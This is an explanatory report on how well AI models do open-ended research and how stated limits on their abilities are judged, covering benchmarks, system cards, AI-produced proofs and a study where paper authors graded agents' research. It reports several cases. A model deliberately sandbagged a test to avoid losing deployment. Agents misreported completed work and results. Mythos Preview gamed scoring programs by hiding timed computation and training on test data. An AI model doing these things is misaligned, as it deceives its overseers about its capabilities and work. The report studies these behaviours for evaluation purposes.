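# Capabilities of AI models in open-ended scientific research, and how stated limits are assessed

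## What open-ended research is and who states a model's limits

In open-ended research, the researcher must decide what to try, what evidence would settle the question, and when to stop or start over. Most science is like this. A verifiable task is narrower, because someone has already fixed the question and a program, a proof checker or a fixed measurement can score the answer. Making a piece of software run twice as fast is a verifiable task, while working out why a drug helps mice but not people is open-ended research, even though it includes many verifiable tasks.

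AI companies now use their own models heavily in research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself, so their accuracy depends heavily on what models still cannot do. Developers publish claims about this, and models produce such claims when asked. Both kinds of claim are stated limits, and they are hard to interpret without knowing which part of research the claim covers and what "cannot" means in it.

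### Models, agents and the documents about them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models learn from data. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

A language model by itself only turns an input into an output. Research also needs something to run the code, read the error message, fix the code and run it again. In this report, an agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a computer and the web, and takes many steps toward a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says the word has no widely accepted definition and uses a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over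 time.

A scaffold is the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies, and then repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They repeated it because a poor scaffold can make a model seem less capable than it is.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score attached. MLE-Bench, for instance, uses 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle and compares agents' results with human leaderboards. Benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and often, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that their tasks must therefore be clean and closed-ended.

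A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. The one for GPT-5.6 Sol is 81 pages long. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger precautions. For example, a company might promise to tighten security around any model that could do a junior researcher's job unaided. If the company then states that its model is below the threshold, that stated limit lets it go ahead without the extra precautions.

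### The stages of research, and which ones a program can score

Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot's answers get worse late in long conversations and wants to know why. The project might go through seven stages.

| Stage | In the example | What a program can score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that this decline deserves three months of work | Almost nothing |
| Forming hypotheses | The model loses track of early text, or users simply ask harder questions later on | Overlap with earlier papers, though not whether the idea is true |
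| Designing tests | Shuffling the questions so that the hard ones no longer come last | Compliance with set rules, such as a minimum sample size |
| Running them | Writing the code and generating ten thousand conversations | Whether the code works and reproduces known numbers |
| Interpreting results | Deciding which hypothesis a three-point drop supports | The arithmetic and the statistics |
| Revising or abandoning | Dropping a hypothesis, or the whole question | Whether some score went up after the change |
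| Writing up | Telling other researchers what happened and how sure to be | Whether the citations exist and the numbers match the logs |

The right-hand column is most useful around the middle of the table. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, divide research into ten stages and find a similar pattern. Checks are strong for coding and execution, where a program either works or doesn't. They are weak for ideas, because nobody can know whether a hypothesis is correct when it is proposed, so it is rated for novelty instead. Checks are also weaker when an agent reviews its results and decides what to do next.

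The survey covers 24 working systems. Twenty release their code, but only nine release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, and only nine report any method of checking whether an idea is new. Nine systems feed their results back into the next step, which resembles the "revising" stage. In seven of those, an internal score triggers the feedback, and in an eighth, the released material contains no evidence of the feedback. The ninth, a 2020 materials-science platform called CAMEO, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment, but it predates language-model agents. These labels are coarse, and a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy only half the time. Still, the shortage of outside checks on revision is clear.

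Kirgis and colleagues explain why better scores in the middle of the table don't automatically lead to improvement in the rest. An agent can improve a number by trying things and keeping what works, but it can't use this method to choose which hypotheses to consider or to decide what evidence would settle the matter, because there isn't yet a number to improve at those points.

Splitting a project into stages also helps assign credit. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes who did what in a particle physics result from February 2026. The result concerned a class of scattering amplitudes (quantities that physicists use to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions) that physicists had long assumed to be zero. The human authors picked the problem, identified the special conditions under which the amplitudes are not zero, and worked out the small cases by hand.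 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified those expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a general formula. A version of the model in a scaffold then derived the formula independently and proved it after about twelve hours. The physics paper could be cited as evidence both that AI discovers new physics and that AI cannot choose research problems.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers questions such as how much of their job each stage takes up. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but described this work as quick. Coding and debugging take up much of the time, even for senior researchers. An AI that took over the engineering could therefore save researchers a large part of the working week while leaving the open-ended decisions to them. One participant also raised a problem between running experiments and interpreting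 them. If an agent tries a new architecture, writes code that doesn't compile and reports a failure, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Seven stages are too few to measure progress, though they are enough to follow an argument. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, divides research much more finely. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore wrote their own list of tasks, covering only AI research at a frontier company.

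It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category splits further. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Each task then carries a rating for how far current AI automates it:

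- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for lookups or polishing text, without changing how the work gets done.
- 2: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves.
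- 5: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement.

Such a list lets a reader break the claim that "AI cannot do research" into smaller claims about particular tasks. Some of those claims are probably false by now. When a benchmark score rises, the reader can also check which tasks on the list the benchmark resembles and which it doesn't cover.

The ratings deserve less weight than the list. The authors call their estimates quite subjective, and Epoch AI notes that the post represents their views and not the organisation's. Averaging the ratings would also be a mistake, because a project in which AI scores 5 on fifty tasks and 1 on choosing the question still needs a human at the start. Some tasks may never need automating. The authors suggest, for example, that AI systems might skip writing a memo of key takeaways if they have other ways of communicating with each other.

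### Four things "the model cannot do this" may mean

Take the claim "this model cannot design a sound experiment". Somebody may have tested it and watched it fail, which is the best ground for saying so. Even then a single bad run proves little. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a definition of capability that makes clear how much testing the claim needs. Draw a question $q$ from a range of questions $Q$ and a prompt $p$ from a range of prompts $P$, and score the model $M$ with some metric $m$. The capability is present if

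$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

that is, if the average score stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording. To show that a capability is missing, a tester has to show that the average is low across many questions and many ways of asking. For experiments that take a week each, hardly anyone can afford this.

Published studies often fail to test models properly because they put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) went through 112,303 records of papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. They used Epoch AI's capability index to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.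 It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave their testing date and used a model with a score on the index, so the larger figure depends partly on guessed dates. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full-text papers on reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering), only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

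Small handicaps of this kind compound. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, 39% remains, assuming for simplicity that the losses are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor add that a study's distance from the frontier doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. They did not rerun the studies. A better model might have failed as well, and a reader of such a paper can't know whether it would have.

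A developer may also have restricted the model on purpose. A content filter can block answers about dangerous pathogens even though the model has the knowledge, and extra training can teach a model to refuse. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model could acquire only through more training. If the restricted ability is latent, whether the model "cannot" do something depends on how well the safeguard holds, since a user who gets around it regains the ability. If the developer instead leaves the relevant material out of the training data, the ability may never form.

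Finally, the model may not have tried. Sometimes it refuses openly, but the harder case is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which examines claims that AI systems scheme, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a model can hold back, but because the researchers supplied the motive, it shows very little about how often models do so unprompted.

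On a multiple-choice test, a tester can sometimes tell inability from holding back by looking at the answers alone. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by luck. A score of 5 is suspicious, because avoiding the right answer that reliably requires knowing what it is. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical tests for faked symptoms. The result was discouraging, because small models told to do badly tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Open-ended research lacks even the baseline, since there is no score that a research paper would get by chance.

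### The two kinds of speaker

When a developer states a limit, it usually relies on evidence that outsiders lack. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance makes its internal research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it otherwise would. Nobody outside the company can repeat that measurement, because the staff, the code and the records of who did what are all inside. The company also has an interest in the result. Readers can still ask what test supports the claim, under which settings it was run, and what the document leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues observe, for example, that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's part in training the smaller model but did not mention it anywhere in those 81 pages.

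A model's statement about itself needs a different kind of check, whether it answers a user's question or appears in an agent's final report on what it did and didn't manage. The statement is generated text, and being about the model doesn't make it accurate. For example, an agent with a working web browser may write that it cannot browse, perhaps because its training text describes older systems.

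There is good evidence that agents misreport their own research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open problems from 15 papers, producing 135 submissions. In 68 of them, the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't, and in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. A survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues, *AI for Auto-Research*, also finds that even frontier models fabricate results and miss hidden errors. These are mostly cases of claiming too much, so they don't prove that models are wrong equally often when they say they can't do something, but they do mean that such a statement can't be accepted without other evidence.

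Anyone with access to the model can easily test this kind of claim by asking the same question a hundred times, letting the agent attempt the task anyway, and comparing what it wrote with the logs. A company's account of its own research department can't be checked this way.

AI models now prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave a leading agent six days and thousands of dollars to work on each of two unpublished research questions, the experts who had supplied the questions rejected both of its papers.

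## Testing research tasks whose results can be checked

To build a test, the tester first chooses a task whose results can be checked, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. The tester then writes a program to score what the agent submits, and limits the agent's time and computing power, because an agent with unlimited attempts can get a long way by guessing. The tester also needs to find out how well people do, since a score of 64% means very little without knowing whether an expert would get 30% or 95%. Measuring this human baseline is expensive because experts have to do the task, so testers sometimes estimate it instead.

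### A kernel that runs 399 times faster

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that a limited group of partners received in April 2026, includes a suite of such tests. In one, the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small low-level program that does heavy arithmetic for an AI model, usually on a graphics chip. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speed-up represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up 40 hours. In its best attempt, Mythos Preview made the kernel 399 times faster.

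A fairly small improvement in the code can move a model from "a day's work" to "a week's work" on this scale, so a result that seems equal to more than a week of expert work doesn't imply that the model can do other jobs that take a week. Suppose the original kernel takes 400 seconds. A 4-fold speed-up cuts that to 100 seconds, a 200-fold one to 2 seconds, and a 300-fold one to 1.33 seconds, while the model's version takes about 1 second. The last 32 hours of the expert's week, which raise the speed-up from 200-fold to 300-fold, save two-thirds of a second.

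The 399 is also a best score. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that it runs each of these tests 30 times and mostly reports the maximum. If an agent reaches some mark on only one attempt in twenty, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts reaches it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

Taking the best attempt is reasonable here because the scoring program can find the fastest kernel with almost no extra work. If an agent writes 30 research papers, though, someone has to read them all to find the good one.

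The scaffold also affects the result. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup in Anthropic's standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one, far beyond the 40-hour mark.

Speed-ups from different tests aren't comparable either. According to Clark in *Import AI 464*, Anthropic's Claude Fable held the record on the public test KernelBench-Mega in the summer of 2026, with a speed-up of 18.71 times. That is less than a twentieth of the Mythos Preview figure, but KernelBench-Mega measures speed-ups against code that engineers had already optimised.

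### Rule-out tests after the model passes them

Anthropic built the suite as a set of rule-out tests. A model that could dramatically speed up AI research would surely manage these tasks, so a model that fails them must lack that ability. A model that passes may have it, or may just be very good at short programming tasks with a clear score. Once every new model passes, the suite can't be used to distinguish these two cases, and people in the field call it saturated. Anthropic acknowledges that the suite no longer provides evidence that the model is short of the threshold.

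| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mark to beat, with estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (best attempt) | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 (4 hours) |
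| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

Anthropic writes that the model exceeds the top human thresholds on all the tasks, but the bottom row of its table shows the compiler falling short of the 40-hour mark. That failure establishes a limit only if a model needs to be able to write such a compiler to speed up AI research, which seems doubtful. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model to decide whether it had crossed the company's capability threshold, and did not use the table for that decision.

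Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the language-model task, the scoring program times one call. The model moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed call only looked up the result. In the forecasting task, it found the test data that the scoring program used and trained its forecasting model on them. Neither trick involved the kernel, although Opus 4.6 had earlier broken explicit rules in two parts of a kernel test.

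Anthropic found the tricks by checking records of the model's actions. It dropped every attempt with this kind of problem, and people reviewed all the top-scoring ones, so the figures in the table shouldn't include results from either trick. A tester who looked only at the scores would probably have mistaken both for excellent work.

### Designing RNA from unpublished data

The card's sequence-design task is closer to laboratory science and has a human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, supplied a small set of measurements of how well various RNA sequences perform a function. The agent has to work out what makes a sequence work well, predict how well the sequences in a second set work, and design new ones that work even better.

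The prediction score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the sequences. It is 1 when the two orders match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The design score is the true function of the best new sequence.

Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, asking them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and up to a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Over eight attempts, its average beat the 75th percentile of the human participants on both scores and the 90th percentile on prediction, but it didn't beat the best person on either.

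This is better evidence than the 399-fold speed-up. People did the task, the comparison uses the model's average instead of its best attempt, and the sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But Dyno had already chosen the function, collected the measurements and decided how to score success. Anthropic describes the task as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design novel biological sequences, and says the implications for longer tasks are unclear.

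### Benchmark scores in 2026

LAB-Bench was an early set of practical biology tasks with multiple-choice answers, and models eventually scored almost full marks on parts of it. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, May 2026), has 1,912 tasks. In some tasks, an agent has to find the right paper before it can read a figure in it. In another, the agent designs primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to be copied, and the scoring program simulates the reaction to check whether they work.

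Leading models were 26 to 46 percentage points less accurate on LABBench2 than on the original. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the more realistic format, in which models write out their answers and often have to find the material themselves. So a model could look close to mastering a skill on the old test largely because the question came with the right page and four possible answers. LABBench2 still contains little open-ended research. Only 14 of its 1,912 tasks require planning a whole experiment, and those specify what the experiment should produce. FrontierScience, another recent benchmark, has more realistic reasoning questions than its predecessors, but Laurent and colleagues group it with largely static tests that miss the day-to-day work of research.

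OpenAI published a wider set of scores in *GPT-6 Astra* when it launched the model of that name in September 2026. Each is the model's highest score at any effort setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |

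The score on Terminal-Bench Science nearly tripled from one model to the next, while the score on LifeSciBench hardly changed. These figures come without human scores, so they don't establish that the models are stuck in biology. A good geneticist might score less than 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. On the mathematics benchmark, a model already scores 97.6%, which leaves almost no room to show improvement. Problems that nobody had solved now provide better evidence of mathematical ability.

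### Mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history.

In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language for proofs in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

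OpenAI then proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^{2.25}$ steps and that no method can do substantially better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the lower bound. He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

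These results are the strongest evidence of what models can do in research. Which part of research they are evidence for depends on who chose each problem, who had the idea and who checked it.

### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator $T$ maps each vector in a space to a vector in the same space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator maps at least one line into itself, and such a line is called an invariant subspace. Hilbert spaces can be infinite-dimensional but still have lengths and angles. The problem is whether every bounded operator $T$ on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space $H$ has a closed subspace $M$, other than $\{0\}$ and $H$, with $T(M) \subseteq M$.

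Mathematicians chose the invariant subspace problem long before AI could work on it. The question is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, begins its history of the problem with a partial result from 1954. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper because of a gap in the argument. In 2023, Per Enflo also claimed that the answer was yes. The answer is no. A five-page paper signed by Claude, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, constructs an operator with no such subspace.

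An internal research version of Claude came up with the idea and found the proof on 14 November. It was helped by another AI result, a construction from OpenAI's October release that it had read nine days earlier while working on the problem. OpenAI had built an operator $T$ without hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces that are mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with $T$. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) That was a more modest goal, because such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces.

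Both constructions assemble an operator from finite blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with $T$. A projection $P$ maps the whole space onto one part of it and leaves that part unchanged. If $P$ commutes with $T$, then

$$T(Px) = P(Tx)$$

for every vector $x$, so $T$ never moves anything out of the part that $P$ picks out. That part is an invariant subspace, which is exactly what a solution must not have. Claude therefore couldn't reuse the construction as it stood. It instead joined copies of the same block through small perturbations, and obtained the final operator as the limit of a sequence built on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces.

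Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with Claude on the wording. A Lean version passed two outside proof checkers. Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one mathematicians meant, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out. An outside audit checked this. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three proof checkers and traced the definitions to confirm that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and the proof failed, as it should.

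### A faster way to find minimum spanning trees

Given a set of towns and a price for each cable that could join two of them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to know whether an algorithm can always find it in linear time, meaning that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. By the 1990s, the only linear-time method they had relied on random choices.

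On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song released *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They describe those ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", in a passage quoted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

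The problem came from the field, the model proposed the idea, and the three authors checked it. This is their own account, but it is fairly believable because researchers seldom gain by giving away credit for their main ideas.

Anthropic noted that in February's particle physics result, humans identified the problem and the model simplified and generalised. By November, models were also contributing the central idea, though people still posed the problems.

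### Whether a proof counts as open-ended research

A sceptic can object that none of this is open-ended research, because a famous conjecture comes with its question fixed and everybody agrees that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. People may also have done a lot of research to show that the question is worth asking. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about how much a polynomial must depend on at least one of its variables. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they cared about it because they had shown that it would rule out a whole class of large quantum speed-ups. AI supplied the proof in November 2026.

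One reply is that finding a proof takes invention as well as persistence in trying ideas. A kernel can get a little faster with each change, and the score rises each time. Lean provides no similar measure of progress. It can verify fifty lemmas that lead to a dead end, so the prover still has to decide what to try.

A good example is the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. OpenAI later showed that five are not enough either. Its proof shows that if any five-colouring existed, a mathematically well-behaved one would also exist, and then that no well-behaved one exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had wrongly assumed that OpenAI searched for a bigger network.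 Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

Some of the other results look more like recombinations of existing work. Before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line, where all of them lie if the hypothesis is true, from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, it combined several earlier papers to do this. Human mathematicians often do the same, and the hard part was noticing that these papers fit together. A developer's claim today that its model cannot come up with new ideas would be false, at least for mathematics.

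The sceptic's point about evidence still holds, though. A model working on a conjecture can try a thousand approaches and use a proof checker to reject every false proof. The researcher with the declining chatbot has no such checker, and proofs are no evidence of skill at deciding what would settle a question. The 372 results also don't give a success rate, which depends on how many problems the model tried and failed to solve as well.

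Research also involves more than producing a correct proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof introduces a bizarre new code, but that the paper is almost impossible to read without AI help. The day after the release, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Clément Canonne (2026) asks his colleagues what theoretical computer science is for. His possible answers include spreading knowledge, training students and solving problems that matter to society. A correct proof that nobody can follow does little to spread knowledge or train students.

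Open-ended research also requires knowing when to stop. In one long run, Mythos Preview spent 60 hours looking for weaknesses in encryption methods, at an estimated cost of about $100,000. Simon Willison (2026) reported in July that the main human interventions were to encourage it not to give up and to ask for something worth publishing.

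## Asking a paper's authors to grade an agent's attempt at their question

No program can score a whole research project, but researchers routinely judge each other's finished papers. AI conferences do this through blind peer review, in which a few researchers read a submission without knowing who wrote it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Several teams have submitted AI-written papers to see whether they would pass.

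### AI-written papers in blind peer review

The best-known attempt used The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers from its second version, AI Scientist-v2, to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would almost certainly have got it accepted, while the other two fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew the high-scoring paper after the review, as it had decided to do beforehand.

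The bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so if three average papers each had an independent 70% chance, the probability that at least one would get in was

$$1 - (1 - 0.70)^3 \approx 0.97.$$

The team had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers, alongside others and at a greater total cost. But this also means that one in three isn't the system's success rate. In its own review, the team judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

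Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. But according to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted after people had thoroughly checked and edited it, and states that human researchers produced the paper with an AI system as a tool. Nobody can tell from such an acceptance how much of the paper's quality came from the system.

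Even when no human has edited the paper, an acceptance is weak evidence, because reviewers disagree so much. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers are also short of time. AAAI, another large AI conference, had 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

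Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit fifty, announce the two acceptances and leave out the rest. A conference can prevent some of this selective reporting by publishing its own acceptance rates. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that a 2025 conference on AI scientists accepted 31.7% of 82 AI-generated papers and 50.0% of 32 human-written ones. These rates are more informative than a single acceptance, but they exclude any AI-generated papers that people discarded before submitting.

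### The design of a shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question far better than an ordinary reviewer does. In their method, shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings or have memorised them, because the paper isn't public yet. The authors have spent months on the question, so work that only looks like an answer is unlikely to impress them.

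The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, the Personas paper, is about controlling a language model's personality. A developer can make a model more cheerful by training it further on cheerful text, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Subtracting the old weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the new ones gives a direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{cheerful}} = \theta_{\text{cheerful}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

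Adding half of $\Delta_{\text{cheerful}}$ to the original weights might make the model somewhat more cheerful, and adding a second direction for formality might make it both cheerful and formal, if the two don't interfere. The agent had to find out whether personalities can be broken down, measured and controlled in this way. It also had to test whether its directions affected a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

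The second paper is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give such a model the records of past patients, with their outcomes, and ask it to predict the outcomes of new patients. If the new patients differ from the past ones, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes arrive months later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when the data changes harmlessly, such as when someone switches from pounds to kilograms. The solution also had to exploit a special property of this kind of model.

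In both cases the authors supplied the question but did not hint at a promising approach. The test therefore does not cover choosing a question, which is the first stage of research.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, on its own virtual machine with full web access. It had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for renting graphics chips (GPUs), and a 120-hour deadline. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could also get AI reviews of its drafts and start subagents, which are further instances of the model that each take on part of the job.

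People intervened three times. They patched a bug that made OpenClaw crash. As the deadline approached, the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The team gave them another 24 hours, for a total of six days. Finally, the papers were so hard to understand that the team asked for more readable versions. Each intervention should have helped the agents, so if the interventions distorted the grades, they probably made the grades too high.

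### The scores and the reasons for them

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote the review for the Personas paper. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto wrote the one for TabPFN.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
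| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa could not see why the agent had chosen its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The agent had apparently picked them by hand, and its results didn't hold up when it tested ten. It measured each trait mostly by counting how many of the model's words appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. Africa called this potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. The paper also conceded that, at equal capacity, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, which left little reason to use the new method.

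The TabPFN agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The agent then recommended an alarm that used only the model's predictions. According to Nguyen, the alarm was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another, and the paper contradicted itself about which.

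Its results weren't strong either. The AUROC, a standard score for alarms, is the probability that the alarm ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. It beat two rival methods on the artificial changes, but the paper didn't compare the methods on the real ones. The agent also wrote its own version of one rival although the official code was public, so even that win is uncertain.

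Nguyen says that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The individual negative results were therefore probably right, and the mistake was in what the agent concluded from them. A blind reviewer might also have caught the bad inference, but would have had more trouble judging the results.

### What the agents did well

The agents' engineering was excellent. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of GPU time and repaired their own computing environments. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed human help.

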